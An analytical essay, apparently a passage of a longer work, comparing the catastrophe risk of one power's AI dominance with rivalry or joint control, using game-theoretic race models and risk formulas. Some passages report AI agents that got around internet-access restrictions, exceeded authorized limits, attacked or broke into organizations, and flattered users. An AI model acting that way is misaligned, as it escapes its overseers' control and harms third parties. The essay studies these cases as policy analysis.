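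AI systems might not refuse harmful orders. A system that collected grain during a famine exactly as instructed would be well aligned with its owner and also deadly. It would not tire, pity anyone or flee the country. If its owner's policy or values were mistaken, it would enforce them everywhere at once, and the small local failures that help a government notice its mistakes might never occur. An alignment error would be worse, because the system would be enforcing something not even its owner had chosen.

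AI could also make correction easier. It could compare satellite images with harvest reports and alert the leadership to a shortage within days, without an official's fear of losing a job. But developers train AI systems partly on what people approve of, which can lead the systems to tell people what they want to hear, as a subordinate who wants to please would. OpenAI and Anthropic found mild examples of this flattery when they tested each other's models. A dictator who rewarded agreeable answers could end up with millions of copies of the same flattering AI.

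Leaders could design these AI systems to suspend a policy unless somebody outside the government renewed it. A dominant power would have little reason to accept this limit, and nobody could force it to. Without the limit, a ruler's mistakes might continue even after the ruler died. Mao died in 1976, and within a decade his successors had dismantled the communes, but AI systems trained to preserve the communes might have kept them running to this day.

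## Counting the dangers that dominance would remove

A dominant power would have nobody to race against, so it would lose the most common excuse for releasing an AI system before testing it properly. It could prevent others from getting dangerous systems. It could also halt AI development for decades, which no government can do alone while its rivals continue. If these benefits are large enough, dominance could be the safer choice even if its own dangers are real.

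### Fewer holders of dangerous systems

Rogue actors, as well as rival states, might cause a catastrophe with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rogue actors will find this easier if AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists spread widely.

Suppose 1,000 groups hold such a system, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it in any year. Together they create a risk of about 1 percent a year, or 63 percent over a century. If a dominant power cut the number of holders to ten, the risk over a century would fall to about 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and most groups would never want to kill millions of people. But a handful of developers can at least watch one another and try to contain each other's failures. A thousand groups that each need only a copy of the software are much harder to watch.

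A dominant power could forbid anyone to publish powerful models and could control the chips that run them. Several rivals would find this harder, because each could gain by selling or giving away what the others had banned. But rivals managed something similar in 1968, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite being enemies, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Software is far easier to copy than a bomb, so a treaty on AI would need much closer inspection.

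Restricting access also takes tools away from defenders. Hugging Face, for example, relied on a freely downloadable model to investigate the attack on its computers. A power that allowed only ten holders of advanced AI would have to decide which victims of an AI attack could use a comparable model, even when its own AI had carried out the attack.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the pressure to cut corners on safety, which several later researchers have extended. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everybody with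 probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum capability *µ*, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, because a team gains little by taking risks if capabilities differ widely. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given the others' choices.

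In an example with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1. If both teams know these numbers, A has to be sure of winning even if B abandons all its precautions and scores 1.1. This limits A's safety level to 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set safety at half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.55. A still wins, by 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both choose full safety, because lowering safety would increase a team's chance of winning by no more than it increases the risk of disaster. A wins again, and there is no disaster.

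The first row of this table is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The other rows use the same formulas, still with *µ* = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns its rival is close behind will drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous as well. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with five teams and 3 percent with two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams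 is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

A supporter of dominance can conclude from the table that removing the second team would lower the chance of disaster from as much as 42 percent to zero, because a team without rivals has no reason to choose less than full safety.

That figure exaggerates the benefit because the model defines full safety as no risk, whereas a real developer with unlimited time could still miss an alignment error. A state that became dominant by winning the race in the model would also have already taken the 42 percent risk. To avoid that risk, the number of teams has to fall before the race ends. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and they also recommend reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries. In the model, halving enmity lowers the risk from 42 to 23 percent without making anyone dominant.

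### When luck and frustration matter

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. In their formula, a state ahead by 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and an 88 percent chance when it is 5.

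More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. But the warning about information holds only for highly decisive races. In other races, states that can see each other's progress are safer on average than states that know only their own, because they often discover that they are too far apart for cutting corners to be worthwhile. Mazarr's advice that the powers gather better intelligence about each other could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on how decisive the race is.

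The atomic bomb shows how ignorance can drive a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would not succeed in building one. A dominant power would avoid this kind of mistake once it was sure it had no competitors, though it might need a lot of surveillance to be sure.

A state that has fallen behind may also be more reckless than one that is level with its rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. The weaker state waits if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it has little chance of winning. If they are very hostile and it is not far behind, it takes the risk of using the technology now, and the danger to both states falls if it catches up.

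This supports the case for dominance once it is achieved, since a rival with no hope of winning has no reason to gamble. The period before that looks less safe, because a state pulling ahead of a hostile rival will at some point be far enough ahead to frighten the rival but not far enough to make it give up.

### Who would pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when a state would stop racing out of self-interest alone. In their model, two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, while pausing means developing superintelligence more slowly and with complete safety. On their scale, a safe victory is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser shares in the benefits.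 If a superintelligence escapes control, both states lose *C*, which can be larger than 1.

The table shows how high *C* must be before each state pauses. It uses the formulas in the paper's appendix for a winner-take-all contest in which both states are fairly certain of what their capabilities will achieve.

| Size of the lead | Leader pauses even if its rival races | Follower pauses if the leader has paused |
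|---|---|---|
| None | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 1.6 |
| 0.2 | *C* above 1.4 | *C* above 3.6 |
| 0.4 | Always | *C* above 4.1 |

As the leader's lead grows, it becomes more willing to pause because it can slow down and still expect to win, while the follower becomes less willing because its only chance is to rush while the leader is being careful. With a lead of 0.2 and *C* between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". At that lead, both pause if *C* is above 3.6, and both race if it is below 1.4, which they call "Preemption". When the states are level and *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so, as in the trust dilemma.

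Sharing the benefits of a safe victory would make winning less valuable. If the loser received 30 percent of them, the thresholds for a lead of 0.2 would drop to about 0.6 for the leader and 2.2 for the follower. So a leader that wants its rival to stop should promise to share the gains and find a way to make the promise believable.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They point to open letters from researchers, the international declaration at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, the creation of government safety institutes, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is better evidence about public opinion than about what leaders would give up. In September 2026 President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

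RAND's two models also disagree about how easily rivals could stop. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two equal countries choose normal or accelerated development, and accelerating means spending less on reducing risks. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x* of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* when AGI arrives. Accelerating is the best choice whatever the other country does if

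(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 percent, the left side equals 2. When the shared cost is below 2, both countries accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. When it is above 2, they can hold back if each expects the other to. For a power with no rival, the left side is zero, so any risk is a reason not to accelerate. This is the case for dominance, though it ignores that the power might be impatient for the wealth and medicines that AGI might bring.

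Abraham and colleagues also model the countries choosing repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is unlikely in each round and normal development brings better returns in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, provided it can detect cheating. In the example above, suppose *c* is 1 and each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, normal development has to return only 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone to keep both countries cooperating. At 50 percent, it has to return 1 more. An agreement could therefore last for years and break down just as AGI became likely.

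Root is more pessimistic about repeated choices. In his basic game, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other. He then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each addition makes the competition less stable, and only the shared risks of AGI help stabilize it.

### War, and the years after victory

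Most of these models can't show whether seeking dominance is safe, because they leave out attacks. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no option to attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a rival might strike to prevent a shift in power, but set this aside to study accidents. Roussel and colleagues leave out that possibility. Abraham and colleagues include conflict between great powers only as part of the cost *c*, so a country cannot choose to attack. Root's model does include strikes, and they make matters worse.

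The omission makes large leads look safer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the leader pauses and the follower races, a lead of 0.2 leaves the follower with a 38 percent chance of winning and the overall chance of catastrophe at 5.7 percent. With a lead of 0.4, the follower wins less than 8 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 1.1 percent. The larger lead removes about 4.5 percentage points of risk. But if it also frightened the follower into attacking, and this raised the chance of a catastrophic war by more than that, the total risk would rise.

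The models also stop too early to cover what happens after someone wins. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a safe victory is worth the same to the winner whether it then governs well or badly, and nothing in later decades can change the result. Roussel and colleagues admit that the loser of a race might later build its own superintelligence. A dominant power would presumably prevent that, an advantage their model omits. But the model also omits any mistakes the dominant power might make with nobody left to correct it. These models help estimate the risk of trying to gain dominance and the value of ending competition, but not the risk of living under the winner.

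### A pause enforced by the winner

David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the world should stop making AI more capable for a long time, "at least after unipolarity", though he would prefer nations to agree on a pause sooner. He uses "unipolarity" more broadly than this discussion does, to mean a worldwide monopoly on force held by either a single victorious country or a coalition bound by a treaty.

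Matolcsi thinks such a monopoly is likely within a lifetime. Otherwise, hostile powers would have to keep pointing weapons at each other forever while their AI kept improving, without any of them ever gaining and using a lead large enough to disarm the rest. He finds this possible but hard to believe.

Once the monopoly exists, the geopolitical reason for racing is gone. The winner's AI then has to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence or other terrible weapons and that no major power invades another. These jobs are difficult, but people can understand them and check whether the AI is doing them. Many AIs no smarter than very capable people might be enough. Matolcsi imagines them designing bee-sized drones that could cut the wires of a hostile country's missiles.

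Building superintelligence requires much more trust in AI than keeping the peace does. Each generation of AI would have to design a successor that shares its values and is wise enough to do the same again. The systems might come to think in concepts that no human understands, and become so persuasive that people could no longer tell advice from manipulation. Matolcsi imagines a large army of AIs, each about as smart, thoughtful and benevolent as the average researcher now working to make AI more capable. He thinks they might keep the peace quite well under some checks and balances, but he would be much more afraid to let them decide whether it was safe to build more capable AI and then align the next generations.

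A dominant power could therefore avoid the most dangerous step in AI development, at least for a while, whereas competing powers might fail to avoid it even if they all wanted to. This ability is probably the largest benefit dominance could bring.

One objection from readers was that people may expect a single power to prevail because centralized solutions are easier to imagine. In the early 1950s Bertrand Russell predicted that by 2000 there would be a world government, a catastrophic war or a collapse of the population, and he was wrong. Matolcsi answered that nobody learned to stop nuclear missiles because technological progress slowed unexpectedly after Russell wrote, and that AI will probably speed up progress again. His critic replied that bombs became vastly more powerful in that period, and that a treaty limiting missile defenses had helped keep the balance. If the critic is right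 about the treaty, rivals can sometimes preserve a balance deliberately.

Another reader doubted that a longer pause would solve the remaining problems, since aligning something incomparably more intelligent than humans may be just as hard after fifty years of studying weaker systems. Matolcsi would leave the decision to later generations who had grown up in a richer and calmer world. A different objection was that an AI strong enough to police the world has already taken the decision away from humans, who have lost unless they aligned it well enough to trust it with everything. Matolcsi thinks that policing the world requires much less trust than that. But he accepts that for the arrangement to be stable, the AIs would need enough military power that people could no longer defeat them, so humans would still have to trust them with the power to hold off every army in the world.

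Another danger is that the pause never ends, because rulers who care mainly about power would have no reason to end it. Matolcsi suggests fixing deadlines in advance. For example, AI development might resume after 100 years, and the first ship might leave to colonize another star system after 200, unless 80 percent of people voted against it. A dominant power could cancel the vote, so the deadlines work better for a coalition whose members can hold one another to them.

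The dangers of waiting also affect whether a pause under dominance makes the world safer. Suppose building superintelligence immediately after victory has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and waiting 50 years lowers this to 5 percent. If the dominant power's rule carries a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year in the meantime, the total risk with the pause is about 14 percent, so waiting is safer. If the yearly risk is 0.5 percent, the total is about 26 percent, so waiting is more dangerous. The two choices are equally dangerous at a yearly risk of about 0.34 percent. This calculation assumes that a successful superintelligence would end the danger, which favors building it quickly.

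### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Many people who want the United States to win the AI race argue that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, has also defended it. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues support it under their own assumptions, since leaders in both use a larger lead to be more careful. But both models assume that leaders dislike disaster and know how much safety they are giving up, and real leaders may do neither.

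In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Though only a partial test, this is strong evidence that competition discourages caution, because even a company founded with safety as a central aim made its willingness to pause depend on being ahead.

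What happened in the summer and autumn points the other way:

- OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.
- Anthropic said on August 31 that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- OpenAI stopped further training and tool use by its most capable models in late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.
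- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

Their rivals kept working. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on August 21, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, within a week of OpenAI's wider pause. So companies in a close race can stop, at least briefly, without a comfortable lead. Even Mark Zuckerberg, who suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down, said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

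But these pauses were mostly short and followed embarrassing incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after restarting its largest run, although it had just classed Astra as its first model with critical cyber capabilities. A developer without rivals might have waited longer. Dario Amodei's September essay also called for coordination on the pace of AI across the industry and between countries, but the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was admitting outside evaluators. That fits the view that companies will accept scrutiny on their own but want others to join them before they slow down for long.

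A supporter of dominance can fairly argue that if competitors can pause for weeks, a power without competitors could pause for years. But the 2026 pauses also depended on conditions that dominance would weaken. Hugging Face could identify the attack on its machines and publicize it, OpenAI had customers to reassure, and governments were asking questions. A dominant power would feel less pressure from rivals to keep going, but it would also feel less pressure to stop from people it had harmed.

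### Would a winner spend its lead on safety?

A dominant power would have good reasons to be cautious. It would already have most of what a more capable AI could give it, and it would have the most to lose if that AI escaped its control. Its leaders could also no longer justify rushing by saying that somebody worse would get there first.

There would still be other reasons to move fast after foreign competition ended. Companies inside the dominant country might still compete for customers, and politicians might want faster growth before the next election. Officials might worry that a defeated rival was building something in secret. Matolcsi expects the people who built the winning AI to enjoy making it more capable, and the public to give them a lot of credit after their system proved loyal and won the war. Their AI might also advise them to continue because it had learned the habits of the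 people who trained it.

The value of a lead therefore depends on how likely the winner is to use it well. Suppose hurrying to superintelligence carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and a careful approach carries 10 percent. Ending the race then removes 20 percentage points of risk if the winner is certain to be careful, but only 10 if there is an even chance that it will be. A state that won by neglecting safety, or by treating critics as disloyal, is less likely to be careful afterwards than one that was careful from the start.

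The Manhattan Project offers limited evidence of what happens when a feared rival turns out to be far behind. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for reasons of conscience soon afterwards, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States had another reason to hurry because it was still fighting Japan, but Japan was not close to a bomb either.

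The laboratory at Los Alamos remained careless even after the war, when it had no close competitor. In August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, the physicist Harry Daghlian dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core during an experiment and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a metal shell around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand only after this second accident.

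## Putting the estimates together

The formula for the three stages of dominance needs only a small change to give each source of danger its own term. Let *b* be the risk of catastrophe during the attempt to become dominant. Let *m* be the risk from an uncaught alignment error in the first decisive systems, meaning the first AI systems powerful enough to defeat every rival. Let *h* be the risk in each year afterwards, and *T* the number of years. Then

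total risk = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *h*)^*T*.

Each bracket is the chance of getting through one stage (or one year), so the product is the chance of getting through all of them. The attempt lasts until rivals can no longer resist, so *b* includes the risk of any war at the moment of winning.

The formula also works for a world where several powers keep competing. There, *b* is the risk of war while they develop systems of this strength, *m* is the risk that a dangerous error in any one power's system goes unnoticed by everyone, and *h* covers later crises and accidents.

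### Fifty years of dominance or rivalry

The inputs in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and readers should substitute their own.

| | *b* | *m* | *h* | Risk from 50 years of *h* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 5% | 8% | 0.2% | 10% | 21% |
| Continued rivalry | 2% | 15% | 0.3% | 14% | 28% |

Dominance has a higher *b* because states have more reason to fight a future master than an ordinary competitor. Rivalry has a higher *m* because several developers are rushing, and a higher *h* because several armed powers can blunder into a war. By these estimates, dominance is safer by about seven percentage points, so anyone who accepts them has to choose between freedom and safety, unless there is a third option.

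### What would reverse the ranking

The next table changes one dominance input at a time and leaves everything else alone.

| Input | Value in the example | Rivalry becomes safer above about | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 5% | 14% | Resistance by rivals |
| *m* | 8% | 17% | Loss of outside checks |
| *h* | 0.2% | 0.4% | Weak error correction |

A determined effort to disarm everyone could push *b* past its threshold of 14 percent. If dealing with each of eight nuclear-armed states carried a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, *b* would be about 15 percent. The peaceful end of the American nuclear monopoly can't show whether *b* is above or below 14 percent.

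*m* is the chance that the first decisive systems contain a dangerous error, multiplied by the chance that nobody catches it in time. If the first chance is 20 percent, the example assumes that the second is 40 percent. The ranking reverses if losing outside checks raises the second chance above about 83 percent.

But the example may already understate the risk under dominance, because the calm that follows victory comes too late to make work on the first decisive systems more careful. If the winner hurried as much as everyone else, its *m* might be close to rivalry's 15 percent. Dominance would then carry a total risk of about 27 percent, still slightly less than rivalry, but the threshold for *b* would fall from 14 to about 7 percent.

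The threshold for *h* is only twice the starting value. Suppose a dominant power makes a serious new mistake about once in twenty years, each carrying the same 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe as in the earlier example of error correction. If each of the four steps of correction succeeds 70 percent of the time, *h* is about 0.2 percent. If each succeeds a little less than 60 percent of the time, *h* reaches 0.4 percent. A fairly small loss of candor and accountability would therefore be enough to reach the threshold. Over a century, the threshold falls to about 0.35 percent, because a safer start matters less the longer the power rules.

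### Negotiated joint control as a third path

One possible form of joint control is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that its member states run together. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal on atomic energy, and note that it has interested policymakers less than a single national project has.

In the example, joint control is safer than dominance only if it brings the total risk below 21 percent. If it starts from rivalry's inputs, reducing *b* to zero would still leave the total at about 27 percent. With *b* still at 2 percent, an agreement would have to cut *m* from 15 to about 6 percent, or *h* from 0.3 to about 0.1 percent, or make smaller cuts in both. It therefore needs inspectors who can find alignment errors and delay a system until its developer has fixed them, as well as ways to keep later crises from turning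 into wars.

Resilience alone would probably not be enough. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it, so developers would hurry about as much as before, and most of the improvement would have to come from *h*.

Agreements can also fail. If *f* is the chance of failure, the total risk is

(1 − *f*) × (risk if the agreement holds) + *f* × (risk if it fails).

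The table compares a modest agreement, which has the same *m* and *h* as dominance but keeps *b* at 2 percent, with a strong one that lowers *m* to 5 percent and *h* to 0.1 percent. The last two columns give the highest chance of failure at which each agreement would still be safer than dominance.

| Agreement | Risk if it holds | Highest *f* if failure means ordinary rivalry (28% risk) | Highest *f* if failure means a hostile race (40% risk) |
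|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 18% | 25% | 12% |
| Strong | 11% | 56% | 33% |

The collapse of an agreement could be worse than never having agreed, because a state that had been cheating would have a head start and the others would panic. Even so, the strong agreement could have a one-in-three chance of ending in a hostile race and still be about as safe as dominance. The modest agreement would have to be much more dependable to be as safe as dominance.

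Governments are a long way from either. In November 2026 President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement in a television interview, and added that American companies had to keep their technological lead. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred name for AI.) At the same summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

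The United States and China have been slow to set up even a modest emergency channel. In September they discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The accord protects AI supply chains among the United States and its partners, and China's foreign ministry responded to it by criticizing closed and exclusive groupings.

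There are also technical reasons to expect an agreement to fail. Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI, and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could not find by looking for huge data centers. If an agreement has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of collapsing within 50 years is about 39 percent. That exceeds the strong agreement's limit for a hostile race. But a late collapse would do less harm than the table assumes, because the world would already have lived through some of the dangerous years.

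Some of the agreement's benefit might survive its collapse. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety could succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, and that it would make the first state to deploy a superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. If the research lowered rivalry's *m* from 15 to 12 percent and the states kept what they had learned, the modest agreement could have a 34 percent chance of collapsing into ordinary rivalry, instead of 25 percent, before dominance became safer.

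### What the simple formula leaves out

The 21 percent risk for dominance applies only if the attempt succeeds. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win a race, so a government trying for dominance can't count on success. Suppose a failed attempt carries the same 5 percent risk along the way and then returns the world to the rivalry in the example. Trying for dominance is then safer than continuing the rivalry only if the chance of success is above about 23 percent.

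But a failed attempt would probably worsen relations. If failure raised rivalry's *m* to 20 percent and its *h* to 0.4 percent, the required chance of success would rise to about 56 percent. For a government with an even chance of winning, the total risk would then be about 29 percent if it tried and 28 percent if it didn't. The attempt might also provoke a rival into making its own attempt, which might succeed.

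The inputs also affect one another. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment work, make cooperation on safety research harder, and encourage secrecy. A bid for dominance that frightens other states could therefore raise both *b* and *m*. If the government silences critics to win, *h* will be higher afterwards. When all three inputs rise, a smaller increase in each is enough to remove dominance's advantage. This happens with *b* at 8 percent, *m* at 11 percent and *h* at 0.27 percent, each about a third of the way to its threshold, which puts the risk under dominance at 28.5 percent.

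Improving one input sometimes makes another worse. Delaying a decisive system for another year of tests should lower *m*, but it also gives rivals another year to attack. If a plan's *m* is based on a patient developer and its *b* on a quick victory, the two estimates apply to different projects.

The yearly risk may also change. If it stayed at 0.3 percent, a catastrophe within a thousand years would be about 95 percent likely. Rendall and colleagues similarly call the eventual failure of nuclear deterrence a statistical near-certainty. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper about human extinction, starts from the same kind of model, with a constant risk in each century. It then considers the idea that humanity is living in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will fall to a low level if people survive, and argues that this idea lacks good support.

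Supporters of dominance and supporters of rivalry can both appeal to a time of perils. A dominant ruler could wait for safer technology, and rivals could learn to manage crises, as Washington and Moscow partly did. But risk can also rise over time. Suppose the government that wins is careful and keeps *h* at 0.1 percent for its first 20 years, but less careful successors raise it to 0.6 percent for the next 30. The total risk is then about 28.5 percent, slightly more than under rivalry.

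### Suspicious convergence

People may choose inputs that give the answer they want, perhaps without noticing. Someone who hates the thought of living under a foreign power has a reason to welcome evidence that this power would also be dangerous, because they could then avoid a painful choice.

*Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis 2016) illustrates this kind of reasoning with an invented conversation. Oliver says that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, and Oliver assures her that it is the best way to promote that too. She has good reason to suspect that he chose the opera first and then looked for reasons to support it.

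Lewis explains why with a scatterplot in which each option has one score for the arts and another for human welfare. The best option for one will always be the best for the other if the scores are perfectly correlated, but seldom if they are unrelated. Most pairs of goals are weakly correlated, so an option that is best for one is probably good for the other but probably not best. One reason is that pursuing one goal can mean sacrificing some of the other, as when people who train to throw as far as possible lose some running speed. Even without such a trade-off, many options are nearly as good as the best one on the first goal, and one of them will usually beat it on the second.

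The same option is more likely to be best for two goals if there are few options, if the goals are strongly correlated, or if a few options are far better than the rest. The convergence claim compares only three worlds, so even if freedom and safety were unrelated, the best world for freedom would have a one-in-three chance of also being the safest. Among a hundred detailed policies, the chance would be one in a hundred, so the claim deserves more suspicion as it becomes more specific.

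Lewis also finds weaker claims easier to believe. He would be surprised if a vegan diet were best for animals, the environment, health and taste, but not if it were best for animals and generally better for health and the environment. Similarly, it wouldn't be very surprising if domination left people less free and in more danger than a well-enforced treaty would, but it would be much more surprising if every step that reduced domination also reduced the risk of catastrophe.

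Another warning sign is what Lewis calls "motivated stopping", when people stop inquiring once they have an argument for what they already believed. A critic of domination might list the wars it could cause and the dissenters it could silence, but never estimate the same dangers under rivalry. This doesn't make the critic wrong. Lewis stresses that Oliver could be right despite being biased, and that Eleanor should usually keep listening to him.

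### A common cause, or a convenient belief?

Critics of domination have a good reply. Freedom and safety are more closely related than opera and human welfare, because they may both depend on whether anyone can restrain the people in charge. A government that nobody can restrain can interfere with other countries at will, which makes them unfree. It can also ignore their warnings about its AI and keep to a disastrous policy, which makes everyone less safe. The two harms would then share a cause, so finding them together would be no more surprising than the fastest runner at 100 meters also winning at 200, Lewis's own example of a strong correlation.

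But unchecked power also produces the main safety benefits of dominance, such as the ability to enforce a long pause. The common cause explains why the two harms might go together, but whether the harm to safety is larger than the benefit still depends on *b*, *m* and *h*.

One test is to vary who holds the power separately from whether anybody can check it. Ask a critic to write down *m* and *h* for four worlds:

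| | Others can stop the holder | Nobody can stop the holder |
|---|---|---|
| **A government the critic likes** | World 1 | World 2 |
| **A government the critic dislikes** | World 3 | World 4 |

If the critic's belief rests on a common cause, the estimates should rise from left to right in both rows. World 2 should worry the critic even if the ruler is the critic's own country or a well-meaning world authority. If the estimates rise mainly from top to bottom, the critic probably objects to a particular ruler. The two governments need similar courts, elections and press freedom, because one can reasonably expect more mistakes from a government that nobody can restrain at home.

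The critic should also be able to name cases where freedom and safety conflict. Giving every country a copy of the most capable AI would make it harder for any of them to dominate the rest, but would also create more places where something could go badly wrong. Lewis counts most of us among the partisans who know that "few policy prescriptions are panaceas" but believe that all of their own are. A critic who sees no conflict even in this example seems to be thinking the same way.

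Lewis suggests another clue: the order in which people encountered the ideas. If people who started with AI safety and thought about domination later are much less likely to accept the convergence claim, bias is a likely explanation on one side or the other. This clue would be hard to use here because most people form opinions about empires and foreign rule long before they hear of alignment, and the few who learned about alignment first may differ from everyone else in other ways.

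Supporters of dominance should take the same test. People who want their own country to win have a reason to welcome the idea that winning would be safe, and some of them would also profit. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying that promotes the story of an AI race comes from the technology industry, and they compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats because they benefited from competitive policies. A supporter who gives World 2 a low *h* and World 4 a high one, even though the two governments have similar institutions, is relying on the good character of a ruler nobody could remove.
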